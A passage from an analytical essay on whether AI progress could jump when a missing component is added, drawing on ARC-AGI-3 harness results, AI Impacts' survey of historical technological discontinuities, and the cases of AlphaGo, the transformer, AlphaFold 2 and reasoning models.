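| Retrieval and memory | Yes, if the memory is outside the model | Yes | Little for retrieval, more if the model must learn to manage its memory |
| Tools | Yes, and most are older than the model | Yes | Little or no extra training |
| Harness | Partly, since the builder needs a model to test it with | Yes | Software work, plus training if the developer fits the model to it |

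Researchers can test a new architecture on small models, but they can rarely put it into a finished one. Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, fits every parameter to one design. Most changes to the design make the trained parameters useless, so the developer has to pretrain again. For GPT-4, that would mean repeating about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Some additions need much less training. For example, developers have attached an image-processing network to a finished language model by training little more than the connection between them.

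Pretraining data are easier to move between models, because language models of nearly any design can learn from the same text. A company can develop a dataset in isolation, spending years collecting and cleaning documents without a frontier model, and then use all of them in a single training run. Byrnes attributed more of nanochat's savings to better data than to better learning algorithms. A finished model can also learn from new data through further training, though it may lose some of its older skills.

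Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding successful attempts. Developers apply it after pretraining, and this stage produced reasoning models. Developers can write the tasks and the programs that check the answers separately, then reuse them on later models. The skills a model learns are harder to carry over because they are spread across its parameters. Developers have to repeat the training on a new model or train the new model on the old one's answers. This stage once took little compute, but when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining.

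A new model often combines changes to its architecture, data and reinforcement learning, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Many small improvements inside the company can therefore look like a single jump to outsiders, even when nobody held back a finished component for years.

Retrieval software searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the text that the model receives. Because the two parts connect through text, engineers can improve the search without retraining the model. The same is true of a memory that keeps a written record. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in that year's paper competition by giving a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code. A memory that changes the model's own parameters would be much harder to add. Each new thing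 the model learned could disturb its other skills, and the developer would need to test it again. Yudkowsky and Soares probably have this harder kind of part in mind when they suggest that something might "click" once AI can keep learning.

Calculators, search engines and programming languages were mature long before language models could use them. Early models often used these tools badly, so the gain from adding them grew as the models improved. Models can now also make tools when they need them. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' movements, then checked its predictions against what happened. A separately developed tool adds less when a system can make its own version within minutes.

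The harness is the easiest part for outsiders to develop, because they need only paid access to a model. But frontier developers have an advantage because they can train a model to suit its harness. OpenAI trains its models with the two features it switched on for GPT-5.6 Sol, and also uses them in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. A harness without those features runs the model under conditions that differ from those in its training.

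### What additions after training are worth

Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results for techniques that developers apply after the main training, including tool use, better prompts, scaffolding (an earlier name for much of what a harness does), choosing the best of several answers, and generating new training data. To compare the techniques, they estimated the "compute-equivalent gain", which is how much more training compute a model without the technique would need to match one with it. The gain was more than fivefold for most of the techniques and more than twentyfold for some, while any extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

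If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in Davidson's forecast, a fivefold gain equals about eight months of progress and a twentyfold gain about 16 months. But those gains apply only to particular tasks. A technique that greatly improves arithmetic may do nothing for translation, and the gains from two techniques that correct the same weakness will overlap. The team also relied on other people's results, from models now several generations old. Still, a cheap addition that gives a year of progress on one task is a small jump on that task, and many outsiders could make such an addition.

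More recent tests compare a single model under simple and elaborate harnesses. The scores below are all for ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small games with unstated rules.

| Model | Standard harness | Other harness | Who ran the other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | All levels | Nvidia |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
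| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | ARC Prize |

The result for Claude Opus 5 is the most informative about separate development because Anthropic, not Nvidia, built the model. TNW reported that Nvidia's harness enabled Opus 5 to clear every level. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had reported the model's score as 30.2%, then the highest of any model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar result with the same model and publicly available code. The harness stored each position in the game as text, and Opus 5 searched those records and wrote short programs to analyse them.

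Harness builders can also do well on the public games because they can study them first. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one harness, Tycho, at 100% on those games on 29 July 2026, for $2,986. Tycho can have a model write a working simulation of a game, test it and use it to plan. ARC Prize leaves readers to check these entries, and a perfect score on the public games is weaker evidence than one on its semi-private set, which the public can't see.

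Even so, the benchmark had existed for only four months when Tycho appeared. Outsiders had brought an important part to a high standard, but they had spent only months on it and had tested it throughout on leading models that were already for sale, so they had not developed it in isolation.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC Prize published both of its scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI began to release it. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, adds retained reasoning and condensed conversations, as OpenAI had done for Sol. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts.

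| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The much-quoted comparison between 62.7% and 99.9% sets Astra's best score without the adapter against its best score with it, and the two runs used different levels of effort. At the same level, the difference ranges from 36 to 81 points. Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest setting than without it at the highest. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

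OpenAI's July work on GPT-5.6 Sol helps explain why memory matters so much in these games. At the time, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

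Astra's two scores come from one model with the same parameters, so new training cannot explain the difference between them. The scores do not show how much of the improvement since Sol came from the harness. On the semi-private games, Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness and Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, a gain of about 92 points. If the adapter had tripled Sol's score on those games, roughly as it did on the public ones, Sol would have scored about 22%. Counting the change of harness first, the harness would account for about 15 points of the gain and the model for 77. Counting the change of model first, the model would account for 55 and the harness for 37. No single division is correct, because each part adds more when the other is better.

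The gap is weaker evidence for the missing-gear argument than it looks, even though a small piece of software makes an enormous difference to a powerful model. ARC Prize removed retained reasoning, a feature that OpenAI had trained its models to rely on. Its removal probably hurts Astra more than its absence would hurt a model whose developer had never had the feature and had trained the model to work without it. The gap therefore shows that Astra needs retained reasoning, but not how far a model designed without it would have lagged behind.

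The adapter did not arrive late either. TNW noted that it uses documented features that any software developer can call, and OpenAI's own products had those features before Astra's release. People who used those products already had the benefit, so the same-day gap between 62.7% and 99.9% does not measure progress at the frontier.

The two harnesses measure different things, and there is a case for each. When OpenAI published its July scores, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported ARC Prize's reply that its official scores leave out each company's special settings to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed under the standard conditions. However, a person playing the games remembers earlier thoughts without writing them down. Preserving a model's reasoning gives it a similar advantage, though access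 to a code interpreter goes further, because ARC Prize's human players did not have one.

Later models have narrowed the gap by getting better at working without real memory. Faisal reported in December that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, up from Astra's 62.7% three months earlier. Models write notes for themselves to work around the lack of memory, and as the notes improve, real memory has less to add. With an adapter, scores had almost no room left to improve. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 95% by November. The three companies reached about the same level within weeks of one another, which suggests that no single developer controlled the important part.

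The gain may also be specific to this type of task. Retained reasoning helps in ARC-AGI-3 because it is useful there to remember what happened many moves ago, but it doesn't help on a test made of separate questions. ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### Three pictures of how the parts make a mind

Researchers expect different things from the final part of an AGI partly because they picture AGI differently. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described general ability as a large collection of AI services. Each would do a limited kind of work, such as translating, designing circuits or testing software, and some would develop new services. Together they could do everything an AGI could, without any one system having all of those abilities.

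People could easily develop parts separately in Drexler's world, because each service has a defined job and a clear interface. For the same reason, a new part would rarely cause a leap in general ability. A translation service that becomes ten times better does little for circuit design. The exception would be a service that many others depend on, such as one that automates AI research. A sudden improvement there would speed up the development of all the others, though their gains would still take time. Today's systems fit his picture only partly. Tools and retrieval are separate services, but one general model chooses among them and does most of the tasks itself.

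Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, expects nearly the opposite. He argues that a mind needs several kinds of memory and learning that help one another when one gets stuck, which he calls cognitive synergy. An AI with most of the necessary parts could do badly on almost any test, and a narrow program written for that test could easily beat it. As with the sound safe, where setting nine dials correctly looks no better than setting none correctly, observers would see little progress until the parts began to work together.

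This would make a late jump likely, but it would also make isolated development difficult. If a part shows little by itself, its builders have no good way to tell whether they are improving it without testing it with the other parts, and then they are no longer working in isolation. A leap of Goertzel's kind would more plausibly come from one project that builds everything together and gets the connections right near the end, as Canon did with its printing machines. Recent language models are evidence against the strong version of his view. They were useful before they had good tools or long memories, and later additions have brought gains that developers could measure one at a time.

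Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks that a mind's content matters more than its architecture. On his account, intelligence consists mostly of a huge number of useful pieces of knowledge and skill, none of which matters much by itself. A better overall design helps to organise them, but somebody still has to accumulate them. If one AI has a million of these pieces and a rival has a thousand more, the rival is only slightly ahead. On this view, adding a small final part would not transform the whole system.

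Language models support Hanson on the importance of content, since their abilities depend on an enormous amount of text. But they also complicate his conclusion, because people wrote that text over decades for their own purposes, and a new model can learn from it in one training run lasting months. The slow accumulation has already happened, mostly outside AI, and a better learning method could use all of it at once. This would be an overhang of data instead of compute. However, developers already train on much of the public text they can collect, so the new method would have to get far more out of the same text than today's models do.

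## How often have other technologies jumped when a missing part arrived?

Drexler, Goertzel and Hanson disagree about late jumps because they have different views of what a mind is like. The history of other technologies gives evidence that doesn't depend on any such view. If adding a missing part to an aeroplane, a bomb or a communications network often caused a jump, it would be easier to believe that the same could happen in AI.

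### What the survey counted

AI Impacts spent at least five years looking for jumps in past technologies, and reports the final results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching online for graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for historical data on measures that each invention might have changed. They left about fifty suggestions unfinished or untouched, and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and deaths from syphilis.

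| | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Jumps that clearly broke an established trend | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one clear break | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Only 63 events caused the 88 jumps, and ten of them caused the 14 clearest and largest.

These counts overstate how often technologies jump. The researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound. Gaps in the records can also make gradual progress look like a jump. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, seem to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, but the researchers may lack records of earlier machines.

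Katja Grace, one of the survey's main authors, wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not common. On average, a trend had one clear jump of a century or more of progress per thousand years, and such jumps supplied about 14% of all progress. She also noticed that the pace of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those a change of pace coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a sign that faster progress will follow, though she called this a quick observation that needed checking.

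Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in the 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Six trends measured roughly how well a product did its main job, and these had only two jumps, both smaller than a century of progress at the previous rate. The difference fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother where people are trying hardest. An index of general AI ability is closer to a measure of the main job than to a measure of one feature, so the lower rate of jumps is more relevant to AI, although six trends is a small sample.

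AI Impacts did not ask whether each jump came from a separately developed part, but its descriptions of the ten events allow a rough answer. Four were unusually ambitious versions of familiar things: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War. Nuclear weapons and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures came from new science. In the other four, a technology that had been improving elsewhere became able to cross the Atlantic. These were two telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile.

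### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years before nuclear weapons, explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about that trend.

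The decisive part of the atomic bomb was its fissile core, the uranium or plutonium that supplies the energy. The Manhattan Project, America's wartime bomb programme, spent about 90% of its budget on factories and on making this material. No existing bomb could have used a cruder core, because too little material cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The core therefore reached a high standard outside any working weapon, which fits the definition of isolated development. Some other parts, including chemical explosives and heavy bombers, were already mature. The shaped charges that squeezed the plutonium were new, and the project developed them alongside the core.

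In a separate post on how major technologies arrive, AI Impacts calls the first atomic bomb the clearest exception to the rule that first versions are poor. The project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and with very little material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before their first test. AI Impacts suggests that without those constraints, they would probably have built a test device that was useless as a weapon. A reader strongly disagreed, saying the hardest part was getting enough fissile material. If so, a crude device would have cost nearly as much as a bomb, and there was little reason to build one.

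Nuclear weapons are still a poor example of a missing part, because the 2,000-fold increase in power came from the core itself, not from unused capacity in bombers or chemical explosives. AI Impacts attributes the jump to atomic nuclei holding far more energy than chemical bonds.

Timing also contributed to the size of the jump. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists mostly thought such weapons impossible a few years before their use. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* argues that nuclear weapons were already worth building by the time anybody discovered how to build them. The United States did not have to wait for its economy to grow or its factories to improve, and it started almost as soon as it knew that a bomb was feasible.

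The change in cost was much less dramatic. By one estimate the project cost $20 billion in 2014 dollars, and by the end of the 1946 tests it had produced nine bombs, each equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT. That is about $111,000 for each ton of explosive power. Building one more bomb cost about $16,800 a ton, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,400 in 1920. This comparison favours TNT because the price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but AI Impacts still found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were better value at first. An estimate from a 2013 plan for new American warheads is only about $400 a ton, so the savings may have come with later versions.

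### Powered flight

The Wright brothers developed the decisive part of their aeroplane separately, testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel and learning to control gliders before they added an engine in 1903. Petrol engines had been improving in cars, but the brothers needed a lighter one and had it built in their own workshop. The resulting aeroplane was poor. It flew a few hundred feet at a time and could reach about 30 miles an hour, by Grace's figure.

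AI Impacts points out that the first aeroplane, the Wright Flyer, was already 40 feet wide, though nobody had built a flying machine an inch wide before it. But width didn't matter to anyone, and the group doubts that new machines start far ahead on anything important. Flying speed rose fairly smoothly after 1903. More than seven decades of records show one jump, in 1956, equal to 19 years of progress at the previous rate.

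The large jump came in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Their average speed was around four times that of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress in the speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic. Grace estimates that if the Wright Flyer had been able to cross in 1903 at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft had lacked the range to cross, so this flight added 16 years of improvement in their speed to the record at once.

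Transatlantic flight is the closest historical match to late adoption in the toy model, but the aircraft makers were already well known. Armies had bought thousands of their machines, and the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the crossing. Anybody who compared the range and speed of aircraft with the speed of liners could have predicted the jump.

Grace argues that people who followed trends in both rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted the jump in speed that came with the intercontinental missile of 1957. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and a missile that coasts most of the way has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane. Developing a part in isolation produces a surprise only if people outside do not know how good the part has become.

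### The Atlantic telegraph

Telegraphs were already working on land in the 1850s, but a message from New York to London still spent more than a week on a ship. The network lacked only a transatlantic cable, which was useless until it was complete. It also had a simple interface, and operators seem to have been sending messages within a day of the second cable reaching port in 1866.

The first transatlantic cable, laid in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered any message longer than about 1,400 words sooner. It failed after about three weeks, which AI Impacts traces to a disagreement among its designers about how signals travel along very long wires. Yet for a message of 140 characters it was a jump of 2,085 years, so a first version can be far ahead on one measure even when it is nearly useless overall.

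The second cable took another eight years, mostly because too few people would support it. Cyrus Field, a businessman who seems to have led all the attempts, kept raising money and founding new companies. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast communication across the Atlantic forward by years. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's view that investors can neglect something valuable. But the work on the cable was public, with demonstrations and failures before the version that lasted.

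### The Great Eastern

The *Great Eastern*, which laid the second cable, is the best case of a jump from scale and spending alone. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, and it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It needed no newly invented part, because shipbuilders already knew how to work with iron hulls, steam engines and propellers. Its size was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate. But the growth of warships had been accelerating, and if that is the right comparison, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

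The ship was a financial failure. A boiler exploded on its maiden voyage, there was never enough traffic to the Far East, and its owners never filled its holds. They sold it after years of losses, and about forty years passed before anybody built a larger one. Ship size jumped because one determined engineer could raise the money, but useful shipping barely changed. AI Impacts thinks many of the survey's jumps in ships and buildings happened for similar reasons, with the materials and methods available and somebody having the means and desire to build.

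### How big these jumps would be in a fast field

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look very large in slow fields. Explosives doubled in power about twice in a thousand years, so a century of progress was a gain of only about 15%, and an improvement of that size over the best explosive would have counted as a "large" jump. The next table shows how many years of progress the same gains would represent if the measure had been doubling every year, as in the toy model.

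| Event | Gain over the previous best | Jump at the real earlier pace | Years of progress at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | about 2,250 times | about 7,000 years | 11 |
| First intercontinental missile | about 35 times | about 500 years | 5 |
| *Great Eastern* | about 5 times | about 400 years | 2.3 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | nearly 5 times | over 1,000 years | 2.3 |
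| First non-stop Atlantic flight | about 4 times | 351 years | 2 |
| High-temperature superconductor | about 3 times | 140 years | 1.6 |

Only nuclear weapons would still pass the ten-year mark. Even their gain would equal a little over three years of progress at the tenfold yearly growth that Davidson forecast for AI's effective compute. The conversion is rough, since nobody knows what doubling general ability would mean. But it suggests that an AI advance as impressive as the first Atlantic flight might amount to only a year or two of progress. AI Impacts did not count jumps that small, so its survey does not show how common they are.

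### First versions are usually poor

The argument that a jump needs isolated development depends on new parts starting out crude. The record mostly supports this. The AI Impacts list includes the first steamship to cross the Atlantic, which was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin, which did not produce enough to save the first patient. The spot of light from the first laser was too dim to photograph for publication. Alcock and Brown's flight was fast but ended in a crash landing.

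One reason is that inventors concentrate on whatever they need to reach a milestone and give up everything else. A bomber that has to cross an ocean carries fuel instead of bombs. Theodore Maiman was the first to build a laser partly because his rivals were pursuing designs that were more obviously useful but much harder to get right.

New technologies then tend to improve quickly. Before 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the laser arrived in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the laser's invention. The first of the new ceramic superconductors, found in 1986, worked at around 30 kelvin, hardly above the old record. The large jump came the following year, after the discovery was public, when researchers found a related material that worked at over 90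 kelvin.

This pattern weakens the case that jumps require long isolated development. If a part goes from crude to excellent within a year or two, its developers do not need a decade away from the leading systems, and a frontier developer could cause the jump by waiting one product cycle before adopting the part. The most extreme versions of the late-discovery argument also require a new part to be excellent on the first day, which this pattern makes unlikely.

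Penicillin shows that a valuable part can go undeveloped for much longer. Experts misunderstood its chemistry and doubted its uses, and AI Impacts blames them for a ten-year delay. Alexander Fleming, who discovered it, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections, but Howard Florey and Ernst Chain later developed it as an injection. Penicillin improved little during the years when few people worked on it. When it arrived, American deaths from syphilis did not drop suddenly, because they were already falling and doctors already had a workaround in an effective, though unpleasant, drug.

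AI Impacts warns that it drew these patterns from examples chosen because they might have been jumps. It estimates about a 50% chance that at least one of its four patterns is mostly wrong. It also says AI could be an exception, because a multi-billion-dollar government effort might produce a first version that is already dangerous, as the Manhattan Project did.

### How far the base rate carries over to AI

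Other ways of counting give different base rates. *a prior for technological discontinuities* starts from 50 technologies that its author considered a random enough sample. It estimates an 8% to 24% chance of a big jump somewhere in a technology's history, based on judgement instead of measured trends. A reply from the AI Impacts side noted that the post's list and AI Impacts' list shared eight technologies. The post had marked seven of these as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of the seven. The reply added that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so the rate for any single one is probably much lower.

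A jump somewhere in a technology's history is also much more likely than a jump at a particular moment. At the survey's average of one large, clear jump per trend per thousand years, the chance of one in the decade around AGI would be about 1%. The estimate is very different if we count by new records instead of years. About 1.4% of new data points in the survey were jumps of this kind, so if AI models set ten records a year, we would expect a jump worth a century of progress about every seven years. A century of progress on Epoch AI's index is 1,400 points, and no jump has come close to that. The survey supports the claim that large jumps are uncommon, but it doesn't give a percentage that can be applied directly to AI.

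Yudkowsky objects to comparing AI with other technologies. In discussions after his 2021 debate with Christiano, he endorsed a colleague's argument that ships and buildings are almost no help in predicting a new kind of mind. On this view, someone predicting what the first city-destroying bomb would do should study the physics of bombs and pay little attention to the first steam engine or telescope. General intelligence has already transformed the world once, in humans, so Yudkowsky thinks that case should count for far more than inventions that did not transform it.

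The objection has force, because any forecast based on older explosives would have missed the power of nuclear weapons. But physicists could calculate the energy in a uranium nucleus before anybody built a bomb. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, and people disagree about what the human case shows. A low base rate is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it is not enough on its own.

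Another participant in those discussions started with an estimate of about 5%. He would have raised it for bombs on learning that they used entirely new physics, but he saw no equivalent discovery in AI. He also thought sixty years of research had already found many of the easy surprises. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks already do.

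A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that AI would be more like big ships and buildings than like lasers or nuclear weapons, and would consist mostly of larger versions of existing systems. The post's author did not think this was crazy but doubted it, because the AI capabilities that people worry about are worth far more than a tall building. Developers are therefore unlikely to let them fall as far short of what is technically possible as builders did with the height of buildings.

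## Did past AI advances arrive as separate parts added to mature systems?

If developers rarely leave valuable capabilities unused for long, AI's history should contain few parts that matured elsewhere for years and then transformed a finished system. The best-known sudden advances of the past decade are AlphaGo, the transformer, AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. This sample probably makes jumps look more common than they are, because its members were selected for being sudden. Christiano's 2018 essay asked for historical examples of a decisive key insight, and Yudkowsky's answer, in a discussion with Christiano, included the first three.

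### AlphaGo

A typical position in the board game Go allows about 250 legal moves, so a computer cannot examine every continuation. From 2006 the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many quick, partly random games from a position and prefers the moves that win most often. By 2015 these programs played like strong amateurs. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind added two kinds of neural network to this search. A policy network identifies promising moves, so the program considers fewer of them. A value network estimates who is winning, so the program does not have to play every game to the end. Other teams had already trained networks to predict expert moves, but earlier methods of judging a position were much simpler.

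DeepMind developed these parts itself, but not entirely in secret. In 2015, several of the same researchers published a move-predicting network that won 11% of its games against Pachi, a strong free program, without looking ahead. AlphaGo's best policy network, also without looking ahead, won 85% of its games against Pachi. That is a gain of about 660 points on the rating scale that Silver and colleagues use, or nearly three amateur ranks at about 230 points each.

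AlphaGo's value network took more work. When the team trained it on complete human games, the network memorised their results. The team then had the program play against itself and took one position from each of 30 million games. The resulting network's judgements were almost as accurate as playing the positions out with the strong policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

The quick random games were a workaround for programs' inability to judge positions well, but they remained useful after the value network arrived. AlphaGo with both won at least 95% of its games against versions with only one, a gain of at least 510 Elo points. But a component that did better in isolation did not always work better in the full system. A policy network that had improved by playing itself beat its predecessor in more than 80% of direct games, yet the predecessor worked better inside the search,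 presumably because it suggested a wider range of moves.

AlphaGo is therefore a fairly good example of a new part being added to a mature method. The evidence that it caused a large jump is also substantial. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and a larger version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away, which taken literally would make AlphaGo a ten-year jump.

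The policy researcher Miles Brundage thought the jump was smaller in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). Rival programs were adding neural networks at the same time, and one built by one or two people at Facebook gained two or three ranks within months. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year. Progress slowed after that, so a forecast made the same way in 2014 would probably have given a later date. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

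He also separated the effect of the new method from that of the hardware. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, more than any earlier Go program that he knew of. A version with one graphics processor was only slightly stronger than the best commercial programs. Its rating was about 2,200, while the largest versions were well above 3,000, a gain of at least 800 points, or about 100 for each doubling of the number of graphics processors. If a Go programmer's hardware doubled every two years, going from one graphics processor to 280 would take about 16 years. DeepMind did it at once with a large company's computers, so part of the leap came from using computing power that already existed but that earlier Go programs had not used.

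Christiano explained AlphaGo in much the same way. He told Yudkowsky that such leaps happen when a large laboratory takes over a field where individual programmers had set the records, and that even then the jump is only a few years' progress. He expected companies to be spending enormous sums on AI well before AGI, leaving no field neglected in this way. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

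The case therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that a small, well-equipped team can suddenly change a neglected field. It is weaker evidence about a field where several well-equipped teams already compete, unless AGI depends on progress in a neglected part of that field.

A wiki page, *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, raises the question of whether ability at Go jumped inside DeepMind too, or only in public. Silver and colleagues describe many partial versions between the weak network of 2015 and the final program, which suggests the team saw a series of improvements. But they do not date those versions, so the improvements may have come very close together.

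### The transformer

The transformer relies mainly on attention, a mechanism that researchers had been adding to recurrent networks since 2014. Those networks read a text one word at a time. In June 2017 a team of eight, most of them at Google, built a translation system that kept attention and removed the recurrence. Chips could then process all the words of a sentence at once, which made training much faster.

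The Transformer was developed at the frontier, since Google was already a leader in machine translation. Leading systems had used attention for about three years, but as an addition to the older design that it would later replace. The rest of the system was also mature. The team used existing chips, existing collections of translated sentences, and training techniques that other researchers had published over the previous few years.

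The immediate gain was modest. On a standard English-to-German translation test, the system scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches human ones. The best score by a single system had risen from about 24.6 to 26.0 over the preceding nine months. At that pace, a further 2.4 points would have taken perhaps a year.

Much larger effects came later and in stages. OpenAI trained its first GPT model, with 117 million parameters, in 2018. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion and GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than five years after the transformer. This resembles early adoption in the toy model. Byrnes observes that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which helps explain why its first test showed so little of its eventual value.

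Yudkowsky said that somebody could see many abilities "click" at the same time between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But GPT-3's basic design had been public for three years by then, and OpenAI mainly made the network larger. If GPT-3 was a jump, scale caused it, and OpenAI did not need a part perfected elsewhere.

Nobody can check the size of that step on Epoch AI's combined index. It starts in December 2021, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution about its estimates for dates before 2023.

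### AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and biologists want to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Every two years a contest called CASP tests prediction programs on proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100.

DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the CASP protein structure prediction contest in 2018. It used a network to predict the distances between amino acids and a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 replaced most of this system. Its network uses attention to compare a protein with related proteins from other species, and repeatedly revises its estimate of how the amino acids relate. It then produces the three-dimensional shape directly.

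DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 in the year and a half between the results of the 2018 CASP protein-structure prediction contest and the start of the 2020 contest. It trained the new network on a public database that laboratories had been adding structures to since 1971, and that held about 170,000 of them by 2020. AlphaFold 2 looks like a late component that made full use of data others had spent decades preparing.

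Yudkowsky described AlphaFold 2 differently. He thought that most of its pieces had precedents scattered around the field of AI, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine so many of them in something so complicated. On his account, DeepMind's decisive advantage was integration. A developer who is unusually good at integration can cause a leap without anyone perfecting a component in isolation.

AlphaFold 2 may have been the largest jump of the four on a measure that researchers cared about. On the hardest class of proteins, the best entrant's median score was about 40 in 2016, 59 in 2018 and 87 in 2020.

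- If the trend is the pace between 2016 and 2018, about 9.5 points a year, the last gain of 28 points equals three years of progress. Two years had passed, so the jump was one year.
- If the trend is the slower progress before 2016, the jump was far larger. At one point a year, 28 points equals 28 years of progress, and the jump was 26 years.

AI Impacts accepts a new, faster trend only after a second unusually fast step, so it would measure AlphaFold 2 against the older, slower trend and probably count it as a substantial jump. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky, who stressed that the result shocked researchers who had seen the first AlphaFold.

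The field had begun to speed up before AlphaFold 2, which counts against his view. The runner-up in the 2018 contest scored about 52, so a team outside DeepMind had also well surpassed the best score of 2016. The contest is held only every two years, so 18 months of work inside a company appears as a single step.

Christiano did not dispute the technical result, but he guessed that AlphaFold 2 was worth fairly little and said he did not know how many people were working on the problem. His guess looks too low, at least for the scientific value, since Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Christiano's general argument holds up better, because protein folding before 2018 attracted far less money and computing power than general AI does now.

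### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 in December, both trained by reinforcement learning. It has published few details, but the main components already existed. DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to improve AlphaGo's policy network, and researchers had been using chain-of-thought prompting since 2022. The underlying language model was mature after years of scaling.

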